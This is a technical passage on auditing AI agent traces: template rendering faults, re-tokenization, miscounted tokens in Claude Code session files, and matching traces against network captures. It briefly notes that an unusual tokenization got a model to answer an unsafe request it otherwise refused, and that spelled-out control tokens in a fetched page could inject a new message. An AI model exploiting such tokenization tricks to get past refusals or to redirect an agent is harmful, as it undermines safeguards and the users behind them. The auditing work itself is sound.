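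Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested both kinds of change on cases they constructed. Sorting a tool call's keys or compacting its spacing altered the text in all nine cases. Adding a further turn to a conversation changed how the earlier part was rendered in four of six cases. The changes happen easily, but these cases don't show how often they occur in real runs.

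Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a narrower test. The test appends a tool result to a short dummy conversation and checks that the earlier tokens don't change, and 18 of 19 model families passed. Qwen3 failed because its template puts an empty reasoning block in an assistant message only when that message is the last one. The dummy conversation has no reasoning and no second user message, so a template that drops old reasoning can still pass.

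Rendering each new message separately and joining the pieces is therefore unsafe. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on a framework for training agents, points out that rendering a whole conversation can give different output from rendering its parts and joining them. The investigator should render the full message list again for every call.

Sometimes the server renders the prompt wrongly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a developer who ran a benchmark of about 4,000 requests on Kimi K2 and got 218 valid tool calls from vLLM, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot AI's own service. The developer then rendered the prompts outside vLLM with `apply_chat_template` and sent the finished text to an endpoint that applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the fault had to be in how vLLM used the template.

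There were two rendering errors. First, vLLM passed on only the settings that the template function listed by name. Kimi's function accepted `add_generation_prompt` without listing it, so vLLM silently discarded the setting and the prompt stopped after the user's message. Second, when an earlier assistant message had empty text, vLLM converted the text into a list. The template couldn't handle the list, so the prompt contained the literal characters `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`. After both errors were fixed, valid tool calls rose to about 1,000. A trace of the failing runs would have contained the correct messages, but the prompt IDs would have exposed both errors.

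Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports a similar fault with Kimi K2.5. Some callers passed an explicit empty value for the reasoning in earlier messages, and the template wrote the word "none" into the prompt.

Even the right template may not reproduce a prompt from the developer's own service. Moonshot AI's service renames the IDs of earlier tool calls to a standard form before it renders them, so an investigator has to apply the same renaming. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, has no template file in the usual format. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a Python program builds the token sequence directly, and vLLM has written its own versions in Python and Rust. The investigator therefore needs to know which program and which version built the prompt.

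### Why decoded text can give different tokens

The same text can correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. Qwen2.5's vocabulary, for example, has a token for "The" and also tokens for "T" and "he". A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization. But a model generates one token at a time and can produce "T" followed by "he". Decoding these tokens gives "The", and tokenizing that text again gives one token instead of the two the model generated.

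On an ordinary chat server, this shouldn't affect the comparison of prompts. The server tokenizes the whole conversation from scratch on every call, as *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes. An investigator who does the same should get the same token IDs, whatever tokens the model originally produced.

Reinforcement learning systems often work differently. They adjust a model according to how well its own outputs did, so the trainer needs the exact tokens the model generated. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores the token IDs with each message and puts them straight into the next prompt. A prompt rebuilt from text can then contain different tokens from the real one, even though both decode to the same words.

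Dong and Qin measured how often a model's output changes when someone decodes it and tokenizes it again. They sampled 2,048 completions for each model and task and counted those with any difference in their IDs:

| Model | Addition | School maths problems | Same problems, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.05% | 0% |
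| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

An average of 2.6 tokens changed in each affected completion, and no setting had more than 0.08 percent of all tokens differ. But the completions were at most 200 tokens long. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens in a run, so the share of runs with at least one difference is probably much higher.

Of the 274 places where the two sequences differed, tokenizing again merged tokens in 201 and split them in 8. In the other 65, a boundary moved but the number of tokens stayed the same, so comparing token counts would not have revealed them.

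A difference of this kind rarely matters to someone who wants to know what an agent read. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models largely cope with unusual tokenizations. Dong and Qin cite an exception, in which a model refused an unsafe request in its canonical tokenization but answered it in an unusual one.

Control tokens, which mark the structure of a conversation, need more care because a string that spells one out looks the same in the trace whether the model received the real control token or a few ordinary tokens. Only the token IDs show which it received. Decoding tokens to text and tokenizing it again can turn either into the other. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports that a control token which leaks into a model's decoded text comes back on the next call as ordinary text. Dong and Qin saw the reverse in three Llama completions, where ordinary tokens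 spelled out a control token and tokenizing again produced the real one. If that happened to a web page the agent had fetched, text on the page could in principle end the tool's message and start a new one.

LMSYS has built a comparison for its training framework, Miles, that ignores harmless differences between token sequences. It splits both sequences at the control tokens between messages and checks that these tokens match. Then it decodes the text between them and compares the strings, so different tokenizations of the same text pass. LMSYS treats a mismatch in system text, user messages or tool results as a bug. It expects some mismatches in assistant messages, mostly from spacing, and logs them as non-critical.

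Someone checking a trace should probably be stricter about assistant messages, since that's where a tool call would be altered or reasoning would be missing. The comparison also doesn't split at the markers around reasoning, so a marker spelled out in ordinary tokens would decode to the same string as the real one and pass.

### Checking the harness's own templates

The harness usually has its own templates. It may build the system text from a file with gaps for the working directory, the date and the available tools, and use other templates for reminders and summaries. If the trace stores the template's version and the values that filled the gaps, an investigator can render the template again and compare the result with the logged prompt. This works for closed models too, because it needs only the harness's code.

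Comparing hashes is quicker than comparing full texts. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing even one character gives a different code. Storing separate hashes for the template, the values and the finished text helps show where a change came from. If two runs have the same template hash but different text hashes, either the values changed or the harness edited the text after rendering it. If the value hashes also match, the harness must have edited the text.

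A hash can't show what changed, so the harness should also save the text once for each new hash. A thousand calls with the same system text then need only one copy.

This check is much more sensitive than a token count. The 22 words that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 would have changed the hash of the system text from the first call of the new version. Such changes are common. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) followed a coding agent through 35 releases and found that its initial prompt grew, mainly because the system instructions and tool schemas got longer. If the trace doesn't record the harness's exact release number, the investigator could use the wrong template.

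The harness should compute the hash from the bytes it is about to send. If it hashes the logged copy instead, the hash will match the log even when the log is wrong. The values filled into the template have to come from the original run, since the date or a directory listing may have changed by the time anyone checks. Rendering the prompt again with the harness's own code can't expose a bug in that code, because the second rendering would repeat it.

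### Counting closed-model tokens locally

An investigator can't compare token IDs for closed models. As Microsoft notes in its guide to serving models for Agent Lightning, OpenAI's public API returns token counts but no token IDs. The investigator also lacks the provider's chat template, but can still count the tokens in the logged content with a local tokenizer. This is less accurate than using the provider's counting endpoint, but it doesn't depend on the provider and it gives a separate count for each type of content.

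For model call n, the accounts are:

input(n) = P(n) + T(n) + A(n) + X(n)

output(n) = M(n) + C(n) + R(n)

The input to each call consists of the user's prompt (P), new tool output (T), attachments (A) and resent context (X). Attachments are material that the harness adds, such as instruction files and the output of automatic scripts, and can also include the system text and tool definitions. The output consists of the answer text (M), tool calls (C) and reasoning (R). The total for the run is the sum of input and output over all calls.

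Here is an invented run of three calls, in which the harness sends back the model's text and tool calls but not its reasoning:

| Call | P | T | A | X | Input | M | C | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,100 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 550 |
| 2 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 8,250 | 11,250 | 50 | 100 | 600 | 750 |
| 3 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 11,400 | 13,400 | 300 | 0 | 200 | 500 |
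| Sum | 100 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 19,650 | 32,750 | 400 | 200 | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The resent context at call 2 is the 8,100 input tokens of call 1 plus the 150 tokens of text and tool call that followed. After three calls, resent context makes up 60 percent of all input. If each call adds a similar amount, its total grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so in a long run it far exceeds all other input.

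The total input depends on whether the model kept its earlier reasoning. If it did, the 400 reasoning tokens from call 1 would enter the input twice and the 600 from call 2 once, raising the total by 1,400 tokens to 34,150.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps its session files under `~/.codex/sessions`, and Claude Code keeps them under `~/.claude/projects`. An investigator can rebuild some of the terms from these files:

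| Term | Can the session files supply it? |
|---|---|
| User prompt, tool output | Yes, from the recorded messages |
| Answer text, tool calls | Yes, from the recorded responses |
| Attachments | Partly: instruction files and script output if the harness recorded them, but not text that the provider adds |
| Resent context | Yes, by adding up earlier content, if nothing shortened the history |
| Reasoning | Often not, because the provider may hide or summarize it |
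| Division of the input into cached and uncached tokens | No; only the provider knows it |

The condition on resent context often fails in long sessions, because Claude Code clears old tool results and compacts the conversation. The investigator has to find where this happened and restart the sum from the shortened history.

Reasoning tokens can be estimated by subtracting the counted text and tool calls from the reported output. But this estimate depends on the provider's number, so it can't be used to check that number. Any tokens the provider counted wrongly would look like reasoning.

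The choice of tokenizer limits the accuracy of every term. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a library called tiktoken, and people often use one of them, `o200k_base`, for other companies' models, but it only approximates Claude's token counts. tianpan.co's *Tokenizer Drift* (2026) describes a team whose prompt was 600 tokens under the model's limit by tiktoken's count, but the provider rejected it as too long. The two counts differed by 11 percent on Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and the team had tested only English. tianpan.co's *Token Accounting Drift* (2026) reports that an outdated tokenizer can undercount English text by up to a third. Both are anecdotes from one blog, but Willison's counts for two versions of Claude differed by just as much.

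The investigator can reduce the error by comparing how much the prompt grows between calls instead of comparing whole prompts. If local counts are off by 10 percent, the error on a 100,000-token prompt is 10,000 tokens, enough to hide several missing tool results. If the next call adds 3,000 tokens, the error on the added text is 300 tokens.

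## Errors in the token counts that traces store

To compute a residual, an investigator needs the provider's reported input count and usually takes it from the trace. The harness or a logging library wrote that number, and it can be wrong even when the text of the trace is complete. If a trace stores the usage of a 10,000-token call twice and the investigator adds both records, the residual is 10,000 tokens and looks like hidden text. Checking the stored counts first can catch such errors.

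### Streamed responses

Most agents stream their responses, meaning the provider sends the answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's API opens the stream with a `message_start` event, whose usage object normally has the input counts but only a provisional output count. The real output count arrives at the end in a `message_delta` event. A harness that saves only the opening usage object will store an output count that is far too low.

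OpenAI's Chat Completions API leaves token counts out of a streamed response unless the request sets `include_usage`. When the option is set, the API sends the counts in a final chunk after the text. If the harness doesn't set it, or the connection drops before that chunk arrives, the trace has no counts for a call that the customer still pays for.

Logging libraries can also read token counts from the wrong event in a stream. *fix(anthropic): streaming token counting to defer input tokens until completion*, a code change in the agent library LangChain, describes a call with tools for which the library recorded 472 input tokens without streaming and 0 with streaming. LangChain had read the input count from the opening event, and the fix reads it from the final one.

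### Several records for one response

A response can contain thinking, text and several tool calls, and Claude Code writes each of these blocks to its session file as a separate line. The lines share a message ID, and each has its own copy of the usage object. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for a program that reads these files, reports an average of 2.09 lines per model call on one developer's machine, using Claude Code versions 2.1.220 to 2.1.251. In the main conversation, every line carried the final usage, so adding them all gave 2.18 times the true figure, and nine times in the worst case. In subagent files, the output count rose from line to line and only the last was right, so adding them inflated the output by 2 percent.

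*TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) reports similar duplication in the logs of Claude Code and Codex. On one machine, one agent's logs held 22,274 records for 9,987 calls, and the other's held 62,090 records for 40,741 calls.

Removing duplicates can introduce a new error if the program keeps the wrong record. ccusage, a tool that adds up tokens from Claude Code's session files, kept only the first record of each response. *Claude usage can be undercounted*, a March 2026 bug report by Jaredw2289-svg, reports that for one day of files, keeping the first records gave 130,785 output tokens and keeping the last gave 648,562, about five times as many. *Output tokens undercounted due to first-write-wins dedup of streaming chunks*, by another user, vibe2viable, reports about 300,000 and 870,000 for a different day. The input and cache counts didn't change between records, so the input total can be right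 even when the output total is wrong.

Whole calls can also appear twice. When a user resumes or forks a session, one of the agents that Zhang and Cao studied copies the earlier history, including its usage records, into a new file. This added 26,578 duplicate calls, 14.7 percent of those they had parsed. They found the duplicates by looking for runs of at least six consecutive calls with identical usage figures, and confirmed them with signs such as implausible timestamps.

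### Parent spans and subagents

Many tracing tools store a run as a tree of spans, each recording one step. The span for the whole run contains the spans for its model calls and tool calls. Vladimir's *When agent trace metrics lie* gives the example of an agent whose three model calls use 2,300 tokens in total. Some logging libraries also write this total on the parent span, so a program that adds up every span gets 4,600. Each further level that repeats the total adds it again.

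The extra total can appear even when the harness didn't write it. Microsoft's Agent Framework left token counts off its parent spans but recorded a model name on them. Because of that name, Langfuse, a platform for storing traces, classified the spans as model calls and inferred token counts for them, which doubled the totals.

The numbers alone don't always reveal whether a span's figure is a subtotal. If a parent span shows a cost of $0.05 and its two children show $0.02 and $0.03, the parent's $0.05 may be the sum of its children's costs or the cost of its own model call. As of March 2026, neither OpenTelemetry nor OpenInference, two widely used conventions for agent traces, specified whether a span's token count should include its children's.

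Leaving out subagents has the opposite effect. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, returns a result message at the end of a run. According to Anthropic, the message's `usage` field covers only the main agent, while `modelUsage` includes the subagents. Someone reading the session files can make the same mistake by looking in too few folders. Apache SkyWalking found 2,910 subagent files on its test machine, but only 107 were directly in the folder named `subagents`, so a program that didn't search subfolders would have missed 96 percent of the files.

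*Changelog* (2026), the release notes of a usage counter for another coding agent, lists fixes for both kinds of error. In January the developers stopped the tool from counting messages twice when a session had branches, and in April they made it include nested subagent runs.

Some calls leave no token counts. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark paper that reports the cost of running several agents, warns that its token figures are low because Claude's logs omitted the calls that compact the conversation and 15 failed Codex calls had no usage data. In the case the paper checked, the compaction calls would have added about 4.5 percent.

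### A worked example of double counting

The records below are invented. A main agent makes calls A and C, and a subagent makes call B. Input includes cached tokens.

| Record | Message ID | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run (parent span) | none | 28,000 | 900 |
| Main agent, first record | A | 10,000 | 3 |
| Main agent, last record | A | 10,000 | 400 |
| Subagent, only record | B | 6,000 | 300 |
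| Main agent, first record | C | 12,000 | 2 |
| Main agent, last record | C | 12,000 | 200 |

The run used 28,000 input tokens and 900 output tokens. Here is what different ways of adding the records give:

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Add every record | 78,000 | 1,805 |
| Leave out the parent span | 50,000 | 905 |
| Leave out the parent span, keep the first record for each ID | 28,000 | 305 |
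| Leave out the parent span, keep the last record for each ID | 28,000 | 900 |
| The same, but without the subagent | 22,000 | 600 |

The second method overcounts input tokens by 79 percent. Its output count is almost right, but only by accident, because the early records hold only a few output tokens. The third method counts input correctly but includes only a third of the output tokens. A total can therefore match another source for input and be badly wrong for output, or the reverse.

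### The February 2026 comparison of Claude Code's records

The largest reported error in stored counts comes from *Claude Code's JSONL Logs Undercount Tokens by 100x*. Its author was building an energy monitor and checked it by comparing two sets of token totals. The monitor read its totals from Claude Code's status bar, a line at the bottom of the screen that receives session data from the program. The other totals came from the session files for two days of ordinary work with Opus 4.6, after duplicate request IDs were removed. The files contained 1,365 requests for February 20 and 1,228 for February 24.

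| Tokens | Feb 20, files | Feb 20, status bar | Ratio | Feb 24, files | Feb 24, status bar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 41,444 | 7,199,162 | 174 | 11,758 | 1,193,366 | 102 |
| Output | 183,829 | 3,208,365 | 17 | 69,449 | 748,337 | 11 |
| Cache reads | 104,353,324 | 114,798,863 | 1.1 | 74,254,777 | 67,710,877 | 0.9 |
| Cache writes | 3,170,696 | 2,717,775 | 0.9 | 2,817,739 | 2,003,545 | 0.7 |

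The cache counts roughly agreed, so the author concluded that both sources covered the same calls but that the files held wrong input and output counts. The author suggested that the input counts were wrong because Claude Code writes a placeholder of 0 or 1 when a response starts and never replaces it. The author attributed the low output counts partly to the same streaming problem and partly to the files leaving out thinking tokens.

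The post describes two further checks. The author logged the status bar's data over 31 calls, and its output total matched the API's usage figures. The author also made four direct calls to Anthropic's API with a personal key, at a total cost of one cent, and the usage figures matched the billing dashboard exactly in all four token categories. These calls didn't go through Claude Code, so they support the API's own counts but don't test the session files or the status bar. The author couldn't check the two days of work against a bill in the same way, because the subscription wasn't billed by the token.

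### Whether the small input values are placeholders

The placeholder explanation is probably wrong for the input count. With caching, the uncached input can be very small. It was 7 tokens in the Cursor record that Lemay posted. When Lemay questioned this figure, Cursor replied that it was accurate and that the new message was among the tokens written to the cache.

One pair of duplicate records in Jaredw2289-svg's report suggests that its input count of 3 tokens is real, not a placeholder. The output rises from 2 tokens in the first record to 1,093 in the last, while the input is 3 in both. The last record has the final usage, so the real number should have replaced any placeholder there. Adding the 2,285 tokens written to the cache and the 22,137 read from it brings the total input to 24,425 tokens, a normal size for an agent's prompt.

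The API usually doesn't need an input placeholder, because the prompt's length is known before the model starts writing. *fix(test): make prompt deterministic*, a code change in another agent, includes a recorded Anthropic stream whose opening event already gives an input count of 124. LangChain's count of 0 is evidence for placeholders, and a record with 0 in all three input categories is certainly wrong, because no prompt is empty. But in the author's own 31-call test, the status bar's field for the latest call's uncached input was 1 every time. The author says the status bar gets its data from completed responses, which makes placeholders a less likely explanation.

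If those values were real, something else must explain why the status bar's input total was so much higher. It may have included calls missing from the files the author read, such as short helper requests that don't use the cache. The roughly matching cache counts don't rule this out, because such calls add nothing to them. On February 24, the status bar also showed 29 percent fewer cache writes than the files, so the two sources can't have covered exactly the same calls.

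The totals can also be compared per request with a network capture of 42,363 Claude Code calls that another user made in April 2026:

| Source | Uncached input per request | Output per request |
|---|---|---|
| Files, Feb 20 | 30 | 135 |
| Status bar, Feb 20 | 5,274 | 2,350 |
| Files, Feb 24 | 10 | 57 |
| Status bar, Feb 24 | 972 | 609 |
| Network capture | 787 | 485 |

The capture's figures are close to the status bar's for February 24, which suggests that the files lacked most of the uncached input that day. This doesn't show that the individual values in the files were wrong, because a few large calls can raise the average. If four calls in five had 1 uncached token and the fifth had 4,000, the mean would be about 800.

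For February 20, the status bar's figures are five to seven times those of the capture. The two may have covered different work, or the status bar's totals may have been too high. Anthropic's *Customize your status line* notes that, before version 2.1.211, the status bar's estimated cost carried over when a user started a new session with the `/clear` command. If the token totals carried over too, adding up the sessions would have counted some tokens more than once. The ratios of 174 and 17 are therefore less reliable than those for February 24.

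The evidence for low output counts is much stronger. The files gave 57 and 135 output tokens per request, compared with 485 in the capture. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected session files from 37 Claude Code users between October 2025 and June 2026 and found 96.9 million output tokens in 140,338 model calls, or about 690 per call. These were the same kind of files, so files of this kind can yield plausible output counts when someone reads them correctly. Zhu and colleagues also state that the output count includes reasoning, which contradicts the author's claim that the files leave thinking out.

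Keeping only the first record of each response would explain part of the February gap. It lowered the output token count three- to fivefold in the two ccusage reports, but the February gap was 11- to 17-fold. Missing subagent calls or inflated status-bar totals could account for the rest, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to determine which.

The author reported the problem to Anthropic in issue 28197. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied there, but its current guide to the Agent SDK covers the messages that the SDK passes to a developer's program. It states that the input and cache counts on each message are accurate once duplicates are removed, and that the output count is a placeholder. The session files of later versions are more accurate, since Apache SkyWalking found the final output count in them for nearly all main-conversation calls.

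Nobody can repeat the February comparison in the same way on a current version because, according to Anthropic, the status bar's token totals now cover only the latest response, and the input total includes cached tokens.

### Repairing the counts

For Claude Code's session files, the repair has five steps:

1. Read all the files of the session, including those in the subagent folders.
2. Group the records by message ID.
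3. Keep the last record in each group, in the order of the lines in the file.
4. Add up only the records of model calls, leaving out parent spans and other subtotals.
5. Mark a missing count as missing, and report how many calls lack one.

A message ID is a safer key than a request ID in these files. Claude Code sometimes writes an artificial message without running a model, and labels the message's model as synthetic. Apache SkyWalking found 97 of these messages, and 24 had a request ID, so grouping by request ID could merge them with real calls. Two real calls had no request ID. In other traces, the request ID may be the only ID available, and it works as long as every real call has its own.

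In step 3, line order is more reliable than timestamps, because some records of the same response have identical timestamps. *Claude Code local token usage summarizer*, by bassam, instead keeps the record with the largest usage. The choice hardly matters in practice, since the two rules differed by 87 tokens out of about 649,000 on Jaredw2289-svg's day of data.

vibe2viable suggested looking for the record with a stop reason, the field that states why the model stopped writing. This doesn't work reliably in later versions. In the main conversation, Claude Code puts the stop reason on every record of a response, and 14.5 percent of subagent calls never get one. Those calls usually have no usable output count either. Of 7,410 calls without a stop reason, 5,739 had a final output count of 5 or less, compared with 101 of 66,751 calls that had one. Most had run their tools and the conversation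 had continued, so they were real calls whose output count never reached the file. Apache SkyWalking marks their usage as unavailable.

Dropping every span that has children in step 4 could remove real model calls, because a parent span may record a call of its own. A model call normally has a response ID, which a subtotal lacks. In the earlier example, a response ID on the $0.05 span would show that it was a separate call and that the correct total was $0.10. If the trace has no response IDs, the investigator needs to read the logging library's code or run a task with known usage through it.

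Programs that store a missing count as zero introduce an error. Suppose two calls have outputs of 400 and 600 tokens and a third has no count. The average over the known calls is 500, but counting the third as zero lowers it to 333. The total of 1,000 is a minimum, and readers need to know that it leaves out one call. A real zero means something different, for example that the response came from a cache and cost nothing.

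Missing cache counts can make cached input look new. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) ran Claude Code on the researchers' own model server, which reported no cache reads, so all of the input counted as new. The paper warns that, for this reason, its absolute token numbers can't be compared between harnesses. The trace's total input can still be correct, but any price calculated from the split between cached and uncached tokens would be wrong.

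With the Agent SDK, every message carries the same provisional output count, so there is no final record to keep. The output count has to come from the result message instead, and `modelUsage` is the better field because it includes subagents. Since version 2.1.277, the result of a resumed session includes the session's earlier usage, so adding results together can count the same work twice, and only the latest result should be used. In older versions, each result covered only its own part of the session, and adding them was correct.

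If Claude Code crashes, the last result message may contain zeros in every usage field. These zeros mean the data is missing, but some of it can be recovered. If there is an earlier result, it holds the totals up to that point. Otherwise, the investigator can add up the individual messages, counting each message ID once, to recover the main agent's input and cache tokens, but not its output tokens or any of the subagents' usage.

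## Matching traces with network captures and provider request logs

Even a trace with correct token counts may be missing whole calls. To find them, an investigator needs a second list of the run's calls from a source other than the harness, such as a network capture or a provider's request log. The investigator matches the entries in the two lists and examines any that remain unmatched.

### Pairing the calls

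The request ID is the best key because it belongs to only one call. Providers usually return it in a response header, so a capture that keeps the headers will contain it. Traces include it less consistently, especially for failed calls. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.247 Major Updates* (2026), the error that a failed subagent returns to its parent now includes the request ID, error type, status and model name.

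A gateway may assign its own ID, in which case the harness stores one ID, the provider's log has another, and only the gateway's log links them. Saving everything at the gateway avoids this. *ClaudeCode, OpenCode and Pi* compares coding agents using three files from a LiteLLM gateway for each: the request, the response, and the gateway's record of usage and cost. The files for Claude Code show that a one-word greeting was sent with 27 tool definitions and used 28,407 input tokens.

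If a call has no ID, the investigator can match it in four steps:

1. Correct any difference between the two clocks, using calls that do match by ID.
2. List the captured requests that fall between the traced call's start and end times, with a small margin.
3. Keep those with the same model name and the same content hash.
4. Accept the match if exactly one candidate remains. Otherwise, mark it as ambiguous.

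Timestamps alone are unreliable for matching traces with requests when subagents run in parallel. ArkNill (2026), in *Claude Code Hidden Problem Analysis*, recorded a burst of 86 requests in one minute. At that rate, a window of two seconds on either side of a call contains about six requests. Claude Code can also delay subagents by up to five seconds to let them share a cache, so a subagent's start time may differ from the time of its first request.

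A hash of the whole prompt won't match a trace to its request if the trace contains a shortened version of even one tool result. Hashing each message separately still matches the unchanged messages, so the investigator can pick the request with the same last message and the most earlier messages in common. Retries have identical bodies, so hashes can't distinguish them, but the response text usually shows which attempt the trace recorded.

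Here is an invented example:

| Time | Capture | Trace | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | Opus call r1, succeeded | Opus call r1 | Matched by ID |
| 10:00:03 | Haiku call r2, succeeded | Nothing | Logged only |
| 10:00:20 | Opus call r3, server overloaded | Nothing | Logged only |
| 10:00:23 | Opus call r4, same body as r3, succeeded | Opus call r4 | Matched by ID |
| 10:00:41 | Nothing | "Rate limit reached" error | Traced only |
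| 10:01:05 | Opus call r5, succeeded | Opus call without an ID, same messages | Matched by time, model and hash |

The trace has three of the five captured calls. One of the two missing calls, r3, was a failed attempt that the harness repeated, so r2 is the only model response missing from the trace. It makes sense to report failed and successful calls separately, since a combined count makes this trace look worse than it is.

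### Calls that appear in only one record

Retries and timeouts account for many of the unmatched records. When a harness stops waiting for a slow response, the provider may still finish it and charge for it. The capture then has a request without a complete response, while the provider's log has a finished call. If the harness tries again, one traced call corresponds to two provider calls with the same body. If a gateway retries the call instead, even a capture on the user's machine has only one request.

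Gateways can also cause the opposite mismatch. If the gateway answers a call from its own cache, the call appears in the trace and the local capture but not in the provider's log.

Anthropic documents two cases in which Claude Code deliberately resends a request. In the first, some gateways reject the marker that Claude Code uses to request caching of a particular block, so Claude Code moves the marker and tries again. It keeps the new position until it exits, so this normally adds one failed request per session. In the second, a safety classifier flags a request and Claude Code runs it again on a different model. An investigator who requires matching model names will pair the answer with the second request and should expect the first to have no match.

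Other unmatched requests are background calls, which the harness makes without showing the user. *Dashboard token usage*, a documentation page from Kimchi, a service that sells access to several models, describes a test with the coding agent OpenCode. The prompt asked for a story of about 250 tokens, and OpenCode displayed 1,973 input tokens and 366 output tokens. Kimchi's dashboard showed two requests totaling 2,513 input tokens and 559 output tokens. OpenCode had made the second request to generate a title for the conversation.

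If OpenCode and Kimchi counted the first request the same way, the title request used 540 input tokens and 193 output tokens. Kimchi's dashboard is good evidence of how many requests OpenCode sent, but it isn't an independent check on the token counts, because Kimchi copies them from the provider's responses. The example concerns OpenCode's status display, and OpenCode's stored session data may be more complete.

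Claude Code also makes separate requests for session titles, subagents and compaction. In ArkNill's capture, 20.8 percent of the calls on one subscription plan went to Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, and ArkNill attributes this mostly to a built-in subagent that explores code. A trace of only the main conversation would miss those calls. The share was 0.1 percent on the same person's other plan, so no single rate can correct for the missing calls.

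The harness may have an ordinary reason for writing calls that appear only in the trace, even though they can look like fabrications. ArkNill found that Claude Code had generated 151 "Rate limit reached" errors across 65 sessions without sending a request. Someone who read only the trace would blame Anthropic's servers for those delays.

A gap in the capture produces the same pattern. A subagent or helper program may ignore the proxy setting and connect to the provider directly. A call that reached the provider should appear in the provider's log, so the log can show whether the capture missed it.

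### Comparing the bodies of matched calls

Two matched calls may still differ in content. To compare them, the investigator parses both JSON bodies, sorts the keys within each object and writes both bodies out again with the same spacing and character escapes. This removes differences that have no meaning in JSON. Lists must keep their order because message order matters. Text inside strings must also stay unchanged, including the type of apostrophe. It's best to also keep the original bytes, since key order and spacing can affect the tokens and the cache.

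The investigator then compares the model name, system text, tool definitions, messages and settings field by field. For streamed responses, the investigator first joins the pieces, then compares the text, tool calls, stop reason and usage with the trace.

LiteLLM traced the July 2026 caching fault in its gateway to a code change that moved every system message from the message list into the separate field for system text. All the words still reached the model, so the token total would have changed very little. But comparing the requests entering and leaving the gateway would have shown fewer messages and a longer system field in the outgoing requests.

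Some gateways remove the cache markers and still return a successful response. According to Anthropic, the provider then bills the entire history as uncached input on every turn. To detect this, the investigator needs a capture on the provider's side of the gateway, because a capture between the harness and the gateway still contains the markers.

The system text and tool definitions can be much longer than the user's prompt. In *Claude Code sends 33k tokens before reading the prompt; OpenCode sends 7k*, systima put a logger between each agent and Anthropic's servers and recorded the requests with their usage data. A trace that omits the system text and tool definitions could therefore lack tens of thousands of tokens as early as the first call.

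Model names need checking in the user's settings, the request and the response. ArkNill cites a bug report in which a user had set a subagent to run on Haiku but it ran on Opus, costing $10.87 instead of $0.0005. Comparing the setting with the request shows whether the harness ignored the setting, and comparing the request with the response shows whether the provider named a different model. ArkNill made the second comparison for 41,306 requests and found no mismatches, but a matching name doesn't prove which model ran.

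### What provider request logs contain

A provider's log can hold anything from full prompts to bare timestamps, and the customer often has to turn on logging before the run. In 2025, OpenAI's Responses API stored each response for 30 days by default, unless the request set `store` to false. The client could use the response ID it received to fetch both the response and its input. OpenAI kept no such record for customers with a zero-retention agreement.

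Amazon Bedrock's invocation logging was off by default. Once a customer turned it on, it saved the request, response, token counts and request ID of each call in the customer's storage, for as long as the customer chose. The client received the same request ID in a response header, which made it simple to match traces to logs.

Azure's diagnostic logs were also off by default, and they recorded times, status codes and similar details but no prompts. To keep the text, a customer could send calls through Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway, and log them there. Google's Vertex AI could copy requests and responses into the customer's own database table, but only after the customer enabled it. Google also let customers log only a sample of their calls, and if that sample is 10 percent, a missing entry is no evidence that the harness invented the call.

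Defaults like these change, so it is safer to make a test call containing an unusual phrase before the run, then look for that phrase in the log. This shows whether the log keeps content and whether its ID matches the one the client received.

### Taking a network capture

A capture requires no cooperation from the provider. Kimchi's guide uses mitmproxy, a free program that decrypts web traffic, records it and passes it on. The user starts mitmproxy, installs its certificate so that the computer trusts it, and starts the agent with mitmproxy set as its proxy. The guide also turns off certificate checking in the agent, in case the agent rejects the new certificate. That is a security risk on an untrusted network, so the user should turn checking back on and remove the certificate afterwards. The saved requests contain the user's prompts and files, and often login keys, so they need protection.

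ArkNill instead set Claude Code's base URL, the address to which it sends requests, to a relay program. This is simpler, but the harness can detect the new address and behave differently. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, found an example in Claude Code's code. If the address belonged to one of 147 listed domains or contained the name of certain Chinese AI companies, Claude Code replaced the apostrophe in "Today's date is" with a similar-looking character. If the address was custom and the time zone was Chinese, it also wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

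A relay on the user's own machine outside China would have triggered neither change. An intercepting proxy such as mitmproxy would also have avoided the problem, because it does not change the base URL. Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged the code and removed it in version 2.1.197.

A local capture contains the exact bytes that left the machine, including failed requests that never reached the provider. A provider log can include calls that bypassed the proxy, retries that a gateway made, and responses that finished after the client disconnected. The log also covers other machines using the same account, so the investigator must filter out their calls before treating any unmatched calls as missing from the trace.

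Network captures and provider request logs may not contain the rendered prompt. The provider can add text after the request arrives, and a client-side capture wouldn't show it. When Matrix got different input token counts for the same request body on two accounts, a capture could have proved that the bodies were identical, but it couldn't have shown why the counts differed.

### The capture study of Claude Code

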